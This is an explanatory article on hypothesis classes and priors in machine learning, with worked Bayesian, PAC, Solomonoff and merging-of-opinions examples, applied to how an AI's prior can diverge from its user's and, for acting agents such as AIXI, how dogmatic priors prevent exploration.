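# Hypothesis classes and priors in AI alignment: how an AI's starting beliefs can lead it to conclusions its user would reject

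## What are a hypothesis class and a prior, and what do they decide?

In machine learning and statistics, a hypothesis class is the set of models a learning algorithm can choose from, and a prior is the weight the algorithm gives each model before it receives any data. Together they determine which conclusions the algorithm can reach and how much evidence each one requires. The subject grew out of the problem of induction, which David Hume posed in the eighteenth century. Logic doesn't guarantee that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, so anyone who predicts the future from the past makes some assumption.

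AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their users and designers intend. Priors matter to the field because two learners can receive identical data, reason without error, and still reach opposite conclusions if they started by giving the hypotheses different weights. If one learner is a person and the other is an AI working for them, the AI may adopt an unendorsed hypothesis, meaning one that the person would reject based on their own prior and the same evidence. Some alignment researchers argue that an AI acting on such a hypothesis could do catastrophic harm. How far that argument applies depends partly on mathematics that is mostly elementary and not specific to AI.

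### Odds and bits

A hypothesis is a model of how the data, or the world behind them, might behave. "This coin is fair" is a hypothesis, and so is a program that takes in a year of weather records and outputs a chance of rain. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to learning theory for alignment researchers, describes a learner that starts with a prior over a class of such hypotheses and may rule some out as observations come in. The learning problem is realizable if the class contains the true process, and the learner's starting point is misspecified if the class omits that process or the prior gives it probability zero.

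Bayes' rule governs how the weights move. Each hypothesis gives some probability to the observation that in fact arrives, and that probability is its likelihood. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, writes the rule one observation at a time: multiply each hypothesis's weight by its likelihood, then divide every weight by the new total so that they sum to one again. The weights that result are the posterior. With only two hypotheses, A and B, the division cancels and the rule becomes

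$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{\text{likelihood under A}}{\text{likelihood under B}}.$$

Suppose a jar holds 1,025 coins. One has two heads and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and starts tossing it. The prior odds that it is the two-headed coin are 1 to 1,024. Each head has probability 1 under "two-headed" and 1/2 under "fair", so each head doubles the odds. After ten heads in a row the odds are even. After fifteen they are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If the coin ever lands tails, the odds drop to zero and stay there.

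Evidence is worth one bit if it doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. The two-headed coin therefore starts ten bits behind and gains one bit with each head. A single observation usually provides only a fraction of a bit, and hypotheses that make nearly the same predictions take many observations to tell apart. For example, if the alternatives are a fair coin and one that lands heads three times in four, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 1.5, a gain of 0.58 bits, and each tail halves them, a loss of one bit. If the coin is biased, that hypothesis gains about 0.19 bits per toss on average, so it would need about 53 tosses to make up a ten-bit deficit, compared with ten for the two-headed coin.

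A Bayesian learner can average the predictions of all its hypotheses by weight instead of picking one. After ten heads, it then puts the chance of an eleventh at 3/4, halfway between 1/2 and 1. Sterkenburg bounds how much a low starting weight can worsen the learner's predictions. Suppose each prediction receives a penalty of $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what happened. On any sequence of any length, the learner's total penalty exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is that hypothesis's prior weight. This is because the learner's probability for the whole sequence is a weighted sum, and one of its terms is $w$ times the hypothesis's own probability. For the coin in the jar, the bound is about ten bits in total, however long the sequence.

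### Why a learner has to favour something

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a counting argument to show what happens to a learner that treats all hypotheses alike. Suppose an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. The learner observes that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict its value at 0.

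There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion. For each answer from 0 to 18, exactly $19^{15}$ of them send 0 to that answer. A learner with a uniform prior over all functions therefore gives each answer a probability of 1/19, just as it did before it saw anything. It knows the three outputs it observed but has learned nothing about the other sixteen inputs. The same counting argument works for any finite problem and is the simplest form of the no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states that if there are $k$ possible labels and all labelings are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error rate of $(k-1)/k$ on unseen cases, which is 18/19 here.

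*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two results that are both called the no free lunch theorem. David Wolpert showed in 1996 that, averaged over all possible problems, every learner scores 50% on unseen examples in yes-or-no tasks. The other result is that for every learner, there is some task on which it is likely to do badly although another learner would solve it perfectly. This second result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't assume that problems occur at random.

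Goldblum and colleagues think the first result has little practical force, for that reason. Almost no random strings can be compressed (at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits), but real datasets compress easily. In their experiments, small neural networks compressed the labels of most of the tabular datasets tested to well below the length of a direct encoding. A learner that favours simple patterns can therefore do well across many fields at once. This explains well why learning works in practice, but the learner still needs a bias, and favouring simple patterns is a bias that works in this world.

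Ebtekar and colleagues find that a learner can't get the right bias from experience alone. They apply the same count with each past problem treated as a data point, and find that past problems on their own determine nothing about the next one. In their toy version of evolution, each creature in an unlimited population is hard-wired to compute some function on the numbers 0 to 18, and it survives the day only if it returns the number it receives. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor handles those inputs correctly. On day four a new number arrives. If the original population was a uniform sample of all functions, one survivor in nineteen lives through it, which is no better than chance. Selection only filters the original population, so how well the survivors handle a new number depends on the mix of functions that population started with.

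So a learner must either leave some hypotheses out or give them less weight. For most purposes these are two versions of the same choice. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that learning guarantees always depend on such a restriction, and that a no-free-lunch result also holds for methods that use graded weights instead of excluding hypotheses outright.

### What a class costs in data

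Once someone has fixed a class, learning theory can say how many examples it takes. Let the class $H$ be finite, let the problem be realizable, and let the examples be independent draws from one source. The learner returns any hypothesis that fits them all. Call a hypothesis bad if its error rate on that source exceeds $\varepsilon$. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and fits $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To push this below a chosen risk of failure $\delta$, it is enough to have

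$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With about a million hypotheses ($2^{20}$), an allowed error of 1% and a 5% risk of failure, the calculation gives (13.86 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 1,690 examples. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about 69 examples, and squaring it, to about a trillion, raises the total to about 3,070.

The formula depends on the size of the class but not on which hypotheses are in it, so it gives the same result for a million hypotheses that all miss the truth. Only the assumption of realizability, that the class contains the truth, rules that out. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the source that supplied the training examples, and the 1% error it allows can fall anywhere, including on the kind of case a user cares about most.

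The formula is useless for an infinite class, yet some infinite classes are easy to learn. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found the right measure of size, now called the VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of marking those points yes or no, some hypothesis in the class produces exactly those marks. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Rules of the form "yes below some threshold" are infinite in number, but their VC dimension is 1, because no threshold marks the smaller of two points no and the larger yes. Rules of the form "yes inside some rectangle", for rectangles in a plane with horizontal and vertical sides, have VC dimension 4. For yes-or-no tasks, a class is learnable in the sense above exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the dimension then takes roughly the place of $\ln|H|$ in the formula.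 The number of adjustable parameters can be a very misleading guide to VC dimension. Rules that follow the sign of a sine wave have one parameter, the frequency, and infinite VC dimension. Such a class can match any labels on suitably chosen points, so a good fit on those points is no evidence that the rule is correct.

A prior can do the work of a small class. In a bound that Goldblum and colleagues use, the true error of a hypothesis $h$ exceeds its error on $n$ training examples by at most

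$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

except with probability $\delta$, where $P(h)$ is the prior weight. No count of hypotheses appears, and the problem need not be realizable. Take 1,690 examples and $\delta$ = 5% again. A hypothesis with prior weight $2^{-20}$ has a true error within about 7 percentage points of its training error. At weight $2^{-200}$ the margin widens to about 20 points, and narrowing it to 7 again takes some 14,000 examples.

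### Three ways to miss the truth

A learner can fail to reach the true hypothesis for different reasons, and later arguments depend on which one applies. For example, suppose a light stays dark for six seconds, flashes in the seventh, and repeats. A learner watches it and tries to predict whether it will flash in each second.

Suppose first that the class contains only coin-like hypotheses, in which the light has some fixed chance of flashing each second regardless of what came before. The data will lead the learner to a chance of one in seven, where it will stay however long it watches, never seeing a flash coming. The true hypothesis is not in the class. (Learners in this position can also do much worse than settle on a sensible average.)

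If the class also includes repeating patterns, but the prior gives "every seventh second" a weight of only $2^{-60}$ and gives half the weight to the coin with a one-in-seven chance, the true pattern starts 59 bits behind the coin. It gains 0.22 bits on the coin with each dark second and 2.81 bits with each flash, or 4.14 bits per cycle. After a minute it has gained 34 bits and is still 25 bits behind, at odds of about 1 to 33 million, so the learner still predicts about a one-in-seven chance of a flash each second. The pattern draws level after about 103 seconds. Whether this hypothesis is out of reach depends on how long the learner watches. With a weight of exactly zero, it would never catch up, which has the same effect as leaving it out of the class.

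Finally, suppose the class contains the true pattern and the prior favours it, but the learner searches for good hypotheses by trial and error. It starts from "always dark", tries one change at a time to the repeating pattern (flipping a symbol or adding one), and keeps a change only if accuracy goes up. "Always dark" is right six times in seven. Flipping its only symbol gives "always lit", which is far worse. Adding a second symbol gives either the same predictions as before or a light that flashes every other second, which is right half the time. No single change improves accuracy, so the search stays at "always dark" and never reaches the true pattern, which has seven symbols. Engineers also train neural networks by local search, although a far more capable one, so getting stuck this way is a real possibility for them too.

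After one minute, none of these learners expects the next flash, and an observer could not learn much about why from their predictions alone. They need different fixes. The coin-only learner needs a bigger hypothesis class. More time or a different prior would help the learner that gave the right hypothesis too little weight. The learner whose search is stuck could watch the light for a year without improving.

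### The broadest prior

If leaving hypotheses out is dangerous, the natural response is to leave out as little as possible. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that takes every computer program as a hypothesis. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the definition for strings of binary data. Fix a universal machine $U$, meaning a computer that can run any program. The prior probability of a string $x$ is

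$$P(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the minimal programs $p$ that make $U$ print something beginning with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Roughly, it is the chance of getting $x$ by feeding the machine coin flips as its program. One extra bit of length halves a program's weight. (Some programs stop printing partway, so the probabilities can add up to slightly less than one.) There is a second common form, which averages over predictors, with weight 2 to the minus the length of each one's shortest description, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two agree up to a constant factor.

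Solomonoff's prior is the best-known case of a universal prior. A prior $P$ is universal if for every computable predictor $Q$ there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$P(x) \ge c \cdot Q(x) \quad \text{for every finite string } x.$$

The constant may depend on $Q$ but not on the data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives it from $U$'s ability to imitate any other machine when given a suitable program. If that program is $\ell$ bits long, then $c$ is $2^{-\ell}$, and in the bit-by-bit scoring above, Solomonoff's learner never falls more than $\ell$ bits behind $Q$. If $\ell$ is 1,000, that gap is negligible over a billion observations. Over the first thousand yes-or-no observations, however, the bound is uninformative, because guessing at random loses one bit on each and so can't fall more than 1,000 bits behind either.

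Universality does not give a neutral starting point, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Neth's example is a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes about 20 characters, while his program for ten zeros followed by endless ones takes about 65. If those were the shortest programs, the prior would favour another zero by more than 300 bits. But someone could design a machine for which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction and "zeros forever" takes a long program, and Solomonoff's prior for that machine would favour a one. Neth connects this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald seen so far is green, but each is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are either already observed and green or not yet observed and blue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit the emeralds seen so far,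 but they predict different colours for the next one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes more generally that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits equally well.

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the prior's success at all. The prior is provably reliable because of its universality, which comes from giving every candidate some positive weight. It need not favour short programs, since one can write the same priors in forms with no obvious link to program length.

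Solomonoff's prior is incomputable, so no one can run it, and an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable substitute would be universal. For any computable learner, we can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the learner gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the learner is, and the learner never predicts it better than a coin flip would. As Neth puts it, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Any learner we can build therefore rules something out in advance, even if its designers don't know what.

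### When the data cannot choose

The function on the numbers 0 to 18 shows how much can ride on this. Ebtekar and colleagues offer two candidates for it:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9 \pmod{19},$$

where "mod 19" means taking the remainder after division by 19. Both send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. At 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. In fact they disagree at every one of the sixteen inputs that nobody has observed, because $f_2$ is just $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, and the added product vanishes only at the three known points.

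Most people readily choose $f_1$, but learning theory supports that choice less firmly than one might expect. The straight lines on these numbers form a class of 361 functions that contains $f_1$. The cubics that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$ form another class of 361, which contains $f_2$. The sample bound is the same for both classes. Ebtekar and colleagues chose the second class after seeing the data, but they question whether anything except the reader's existing preference for straight lines makes the first class look less contrived. They defend that preference by arguing that $f_1$ is more accessible to us. A program that anyone could have written beforehand would settle on $f_1$ after the first observation, whereas a program that singled out $f_2$ that early would need built-in information equivalent to the other two observations. That seems right, but the argument depends on the information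 we start with, and a learner with different built-in information might find $f_2$ more accessible.

Bayes' rule doesn't separate the two functions either. Both gave the observed values probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. A learner that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 for $f_1$ over $f_2$ still has those odds, so it favors the answer 0 over 9. With the odds reversed, it would favor 9 just as confidently. Observing the value at any of the other sixteen inputs would distinguish the two functions, but until then the prior alone determines which one the learner favors.

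## When do learners with different priors come to agree, and when do they not?

Classic results show that learners with different priors can come to agree as they see more data. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known of these results in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes it as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data." Most of the ways agreement can fail depend on what counts as "too opinionated" and what counts as "common data".

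### The merging theorem

Imagine two people who watch the same endless stream of observations. Each starts with a probability distribution over whole streams, which is the average of that person's hypotheses, weighted by their prior. Call the two distributions $P$ and $Q$. After the observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the distance between the two people's beliefs is

$$d_n = \sup_D \left| P(D \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) - Q(D \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \right|,$$

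the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one future event $D$. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses this measure, the total variation distance, to state the theorem. The event can concern the next observation or the entire rest of the stream.

If every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$, the theorem guarantees that $d_n$ shrinks to zero with probability 1 under $Q$. So if the person who holds $P$ hasn't ruled out anything that the person who holds $Q$ thinks possible, the person who holds $Q$ can be certain that the two will end up in agreement. If neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible, both can be certain of it, however else their priors differ.

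QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by tracking the ratio of the probabilities the two people gave to the data so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio settles at a positive number. That is only possible if their forecasts converge, because as long as the forecasts differ substantially, new observations keep being more probable under one forecast than the other, which keeps the ratio moving.

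In the lecture's main example, a sceptic and an optimist initially put the chance of heads at 1/9 and 8/9. They watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart. Yet $d_n$ has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, because it also covers events in the very long run, such as whether the share of heads will end up above 64%. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) studies a weaker kind of agreement, introduced by Kalai and Lehrer in 1994, that covers only the next observation and is enough for many purposes.

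*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that on a Bayesian reading, the theorem describes what one forecaster believes will happen. Two people can be certain that they will agree and both be wrong about the world. To get a guarantee about the truth, let $Q$ be the true process. If a learner's prior gives $Q$ any positive weight, the condition holds and the learner's forecasts merge with the truth. A smooth prior over a coin's bias doesn't meet the condition, because it gives each exact bias probability zero. QuantEcon shows that a learner with this prior makes forecasts of the entire future that never merge with the truth, although its forecasts for the next toss converge on the right value.

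Without this condition, learners may never agree. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Neither will ever update, so their forecasts for the next toss will always differ by 45 percentage points. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary for merging.

The theorem also doesn't specify how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior. After 2,000 tosses the average $d_n$ was still 0.30. Progress was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, a bias the optimist had considered extremely unlikely.

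### How many mistakes a prior can cost

A universal prior gives a firmer guarantee, because the constant $c$ in its definition ensures that the learner's total penalty never exceeds that of a computable predictor $Q$ by more than $\log_2(1/c)$ bits. If $Q$ predicts every bit of the true sequence with certainty, it has no penalty, so the learner's total penalty is at most $\log_2(1/c)$ bits. The learner makes a mistake when it gives the bit that arrives a probability of one half or less. Each mistake adds at least one bit to its penalty, so it can make at most $\log_2(1/c)$ mistakes. If $c$ is $2^{-30}$, it makes at most 30 mistakes, even on an infinite sequence.

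Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that switching to a different universal machine changes the bound only by a constant. Two learners with different universal priors will therefore both eventually stop making mistakes on such a sequence, and then predict the same bits. But the bound limits only the number of mistakes, not when they happen. A learner might predict perfectly for years and then make a mistake when it would do serious harm.

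The same arithmetic applies to an AI and its user. Suppose the AI's prior gives the user's favoured hypothesis odds of $2^{-30}$ against a rival, or about one to a billion. Suppose also that the user's hypothesis is correct and gains an average of 0.1 bit on the rival per observation. The AI then needs about 300 observations to reach even odds, and another 100 to favour the user's hypothesis by a thousand to one. After 200 observations, the odds are still a thousand to one against the user's hypothesis, and the AI acts as if that hypothesis were false.

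An average of 0.1 bit per observation can arise in different ways. Every observation may slightly favour the user's hypothesis, or 99 in every 100 may provide no evidence while the remaining one provides ten bits. In the second case, if the training set leaves out the informative observations, the odds stay at $2^{-30}$ even after 300 million observations.

### Questions the data never test

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, whose theorem concerns agreement about future observations in the shared stream. Two learners whose hypotheses make the same predictions about that stream already agree in this sense, and their remaining disagreement is about things outside it. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, observe that these are often the things people care about. For example, economists assessing a policy want to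 know what it would do if adopted, and they can disagree about that even if they agree on how future studies of similar policies will turn out.

Learners with different priors often keep disagreeing about actions that nobody tries. Suppose a machine has two buttons and a person only ever presses the left one. One hypothesis is that the right button pays twice as much, and another is that it pays nothing. Both make the same predictions about the left button, so pressing it never changes the odds between them. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that a learner's predictions converge only for the policy it follows, and that the learner may keep false beliefs about what would have happened under another. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work in game theory by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, in which players' superstitions about untried moves persist for the same reason.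 Such beliefs can prevent their own correction, since a person who thinks the right button pays nothing has no reason to press it.

### Inconsistent Bayes estimates

A learner can also receive informative data forever, give some weight to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth, and still converge on something false. David Freedman found the first examples in 1963, using data made up of whole numbers. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), some critics objected that you would already have to know the truth to construct such a misleading prior, and Freedman published another example in 1965.

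In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found the same failure in an ordinary-looking problem. A scientist measures a quantity many times to estimate it. The errors are random and symmetric around zero, but their distribution is unknown, so the scientist uses a standard prior for unknown distributions, the Dirichlet process. *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015) describes the result: for some smooth, symmetric error distributions that peak at zero, the posterior fails to settle on the true value. An earlier theorem by Joseph Doob had seemed to rule this out. It guarantees that the posterior settles on the true value except for a set of values to which the prior gives probability zero, but when there are infinitely many unknowns, that set can include cases that matter.

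Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, shows how this can happen with an example that is much easier to follow. An analyst wants to learn a distribution from $N$ measurements. The analyst has a prior guess, $H$, and treats it as worth $\alpha$ observations, so that the estimate is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+N}\,H + \frac{N}{\alpha+N}\,(\text{observed data}).$$

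If $\alpha$ is fixed, the guess has less influence as data accumulate. But suppose the analyst doesn't know how much to trust the guess and puts a prior on $\alpha$ too. The model is again a Dirichlet process, which implies that some measurements will repeat exactly, and that repeats are rarer when $\alpha$ is larger. Measurements on a continuous scale never repeat exactly. Under this model, the absence of repeats is therefore evidence for a large $\alpha$, so the analyst relies more on the guess, however bad it is.

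The outcome depends on how quickly the prior on $\alpha$ falls off. If it falls off like a normal curve, the estimate converges on the truth. If it is proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$, then $\alpha$ grows in proportion to $N$, and solving Linero's equation for the limit gives the guess a permanent weight of about 32%. With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off even more slowly, the posterior converges on the analyst's original guess, $H$, as the data grow without limit. Linero came across this mistake while reviewing the work of an analyst who had wanted to "express ignorance" about how much weight the guess deserved.

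These priors all put some probability near every possible distribution, but that requirement is too weak because "near" here ignores how well a hypothesis scores on the data. Lorraine Schwartz proved in the 1960s that a stronger condition is enough. For every positive $\delta$, however small, the prior must give positive weight to hypotheses that score, on average, less than $\delta$ bits per observation worse than the truth. In Linero's example, every hypothesis scores infinitely many bits worse, since each implies exact repeats. The failure is therefore closely related to misspecification.

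Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, argue that failures are very hard to produce once Schwartz's condition holds. They know of only one example, Andrew Barron's, and it involves a stricter standard of success than Schwartz's. Barron's prior includes rapidly oscillating densities that imitate the uniform distribution, and it fails only if the truth is exactly uniform. Bariletto and Walker prove that, for a broad class of models, such failures require a prior tailored to the distribution the learner is trying to discover. Their argument is persuasive in the setting they study, independent draws from a single source, and it makes Diaconis and Freedman's result a poor reason to expect learning to usually go wrong. But a designer still can't assume that a prior is safe because it puts some weight near the truth, as Linero's analyst did.

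### Disagreement about how to read the evidence

Acemoglu and colleagues study a simpler example with two possible states of the world, A and B, and two signals, a and b. In the textbook version, everyone knows how accurate the signals are. If signal a appears 70% of the time in state A and 30% of the time in state B, everyone can identify the state from a long enough record of signals, so they end up agreeing.

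Now suppose two people are slightly unsure of the signals' accuracy. The first is 99% confident that it lies between 69% and 71%, and the second is 99% confident that it lies between 74% and 76%. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals are uninformative and could appear at any rate in either state. The first starts by giving state A a probability of 1/3, and the second starts by giving it 2/3.

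Suppose signal a appears 70% of the time in the long run. The first person expected this rate in state A, so by the paper's formula their probability for A rises to about 99.96%. The second person expected 75% or 25%, so a rate of 70% suggests to them that the signals are uninformative, and their probability for A stays at 2/3. If the rate is 75% instead, the second person becomes nearly certain of A, and the first stays at 1/3. At every possible long-run rate, the two remain at least about 1/3 apart, however much data they share, even though they agree completely about how often signal a will appear in future. Before seeing any data, each is nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other will not.

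Acemoglu and colleagues argue that people may not even know which conclusion a signal supports. They give the example of inspectors searching for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but if the inspectors found it in every building in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

How much such doubts matter depends on how quickly the probability each person assigns to an accuracy falls as it gets further from the one they expect. In a standard version of the model, a tiny amount of uncertainty is enough to cause lasting disagreement if the probabilities fall slowly, as a power of the distance from the expected value. If they fall exponentially or faster, tiny uncertainty causes only tiny disagreement. The paper also proves that when uncertainty is small, the two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before they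 separate. Agreement over a long trial period is therefore weak evidence of lasting agreement. An AI that learned its user's wishes from ratings would face the same problem if it were also unsure how reliable the ratings were.

### Learners that act

So far, the learner's actions have not affected the data it receives. A learner that acts also influences which data it gets, and some of its actions can't be undone. The standard measure of success in this setting is regret, which is how much worse the learner does than if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. A regret bound guarantees that regret stays below some limit under every hypothesis in the class, including those the prior gives little weight. If the limit grows more slowly than time, the learner's average regret per step shrinks to zero, which is a reasonable definition of having learned.

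*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, gives an example in which no such bound is possible. In the first environment, action A leads permanently to a bad state and action B permanently to a good one, and in the second environment the outcomes are swapped. Let the reward per step be 0 in the bad state and 1 in the good state. The learner has to choose before it has any evidence. If it chooses A with probability $p$, its expected regret after $T$ steps is $pT$ in the first environment and $(1-p)T$ in the second, and at least one of these is $T/2$ or more. Over 1,000 steps, every learner has an expected regret of at least 500 in one of the two environments. If the learner could switch after the first step, it could try A once, see the result, and keep its regret to at most 1.

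The bad state is a trap, which means the learner cannot leave it. When traps are possible, the prior alone may determine the outcome. A user who is 99% sure of being in the first environment would choose B, but an AI that gives that environment a probability of 49% would choose A. If the user is right, the AI learns this from its first observation, but by then it is in the trap.

Learning can be slow even when there are no traps. Kosoy's overview also describes a game in which the agent earns a reward only after typing a secret password, and starts again after each wrong attempt. No mistake is irreversible, but each one eliminates only one possible password. If the password is 30 random bits, the agent needs more than 500 million attempts on average.

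### A prior that prevents exploration

Leike and Hutter show how far a bad prior can mislead a learner that chooses actions, even if the prior is universal, meaning that it gives every computable environment some probability. They study AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts with a universal prior, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. AIXI has unlimited computing power by definition, so no computer can run it, and its failures don't come from a lack of computing power.

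Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing. Let $\xi$ be the agent's original weighted average of all environments. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but pays zero forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call that outcome hell. They combine the two into a new prior,

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi,$$

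where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The new prior is still universal, because every environment keeps some weight through $\xi$.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it observes, so the odds between them never change and $\nu$ keeps its probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it can earn reward only under $\xi$, so its expected reward is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. It will therefore stick to $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure leads to hell, and it will keep to a policy that earns 0.02 even if it could earn 1 by departing from it.

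Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The agent reasons correctly and learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it never takes the exploratory action that would show that the threat is empty. In one of their examples, the policy $\pi$ predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. An agent with this prior earns 1/3 per bit, less than it would by guessing at random.

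Any universal prior will do for a learner that only predicts, but not for one that acts. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the dogmatic prior puts the original prior at a disadvantage of only about seven bits, so a passive learner would make at most a few extra mistakes. An acting learner with the dogmatic prior can permanently lose almost all the reward available to it.

Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, and nobody is likely to choose one on purpose. But they have no definition of a natural prior that would exclude these priors. One proposal is to accept a universal machine only if it and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program. For a simple policy such as doing nothing, the dogmatic prior may well pass that test. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof beyond universal priors to weighted averages of environments more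 generally. However, Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent does come to act optimally in a class of environments where it can always recover from its mistakes, provided it cares enough about the distant future.

Forcing the agent to explore is a partial solution. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, whichever universal prior it starts with. By this standard, an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if it can do no better there. BayesExp also has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If an agent avoids everything it expects to be bad given its prior, it may never discover that the prior is wrong, but an agent that tests everything will eventually test something fatal. One possible solution is for the agent to ask a human before taking a risk.

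### Which disagreements more data cures

When an AI and its user disagree, the size of the gap between their priors often matters less than whether the data can narrow it. A hypothesis that starts 300 bits behind, at odds of 1 to 2^300, catches up after about 3,000 observations if it gains 0.1 bit from each, while a hypothesis that starts one bit behind never catches up if it gains nothing. More data of the same kind resolves the first disagreement, provided that the AI gave the hypothesis a nonzero prior and that its errors in the meantime are tolerable.

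Resolving the second disagreement requires different data, such as inputs missing from the training set, a trial of an untried action, or an independent check on what the signals mean. If the only informative trial is irreversible, the AI can't safely collect the data itself, and its prior will determine what it does unless someone who knows better intervenes.

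## What does a learner conclude when the truth is not among its hypotheses?

The merging theorem helps only a learner whose prior allows for the true process. If every hypothesis in the class is false, the weights still sum to one, so the learner ends up favouring a false hypothesis. When the observations are independent draws from one source, statisticians can usually predict which one that will be.

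### The closest hypothesis

The prediction uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a hypothesis $P$ is from the true distribution $P^*$:

$$D(P^* \,\|\, P) = \sum_x P^*(x) \log_2 \frac{P^*(x)}{P(x)}.$$

This is how many more bits of penalty $P$ receives per observation than the truth does, on average, and it is zero only if the two are identical. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, the hypothesis "fair" has a divergence of 0.19 bits and "70% heads" has a divergence of 0.009 bits. If a learner has only these two hypotheses, the lead of "70% heads" over "fair" grows without limit, by about 0.18 bits per toss on average.

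Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, even when the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended this in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* to classes with infinitely many unknowns, provided that the prior puts enough weight near the closest hypothesis and the class is not too complex.

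Berk also showed that if several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example. A coin is fair, but the learner believes that it lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Each head quadruples the odds in favour of 80%, and each tail divides them by four. The two hypotheses are equally wrong, yet after 10,000 tosses there is about a 60% chance that the odds favour one of them by more than $2^{100}$ to 1. As the tosses continue, the favourite will keep changing forever. The learner is nearly always close to certain of one hypothesis, even though the other is just as close to the truth.

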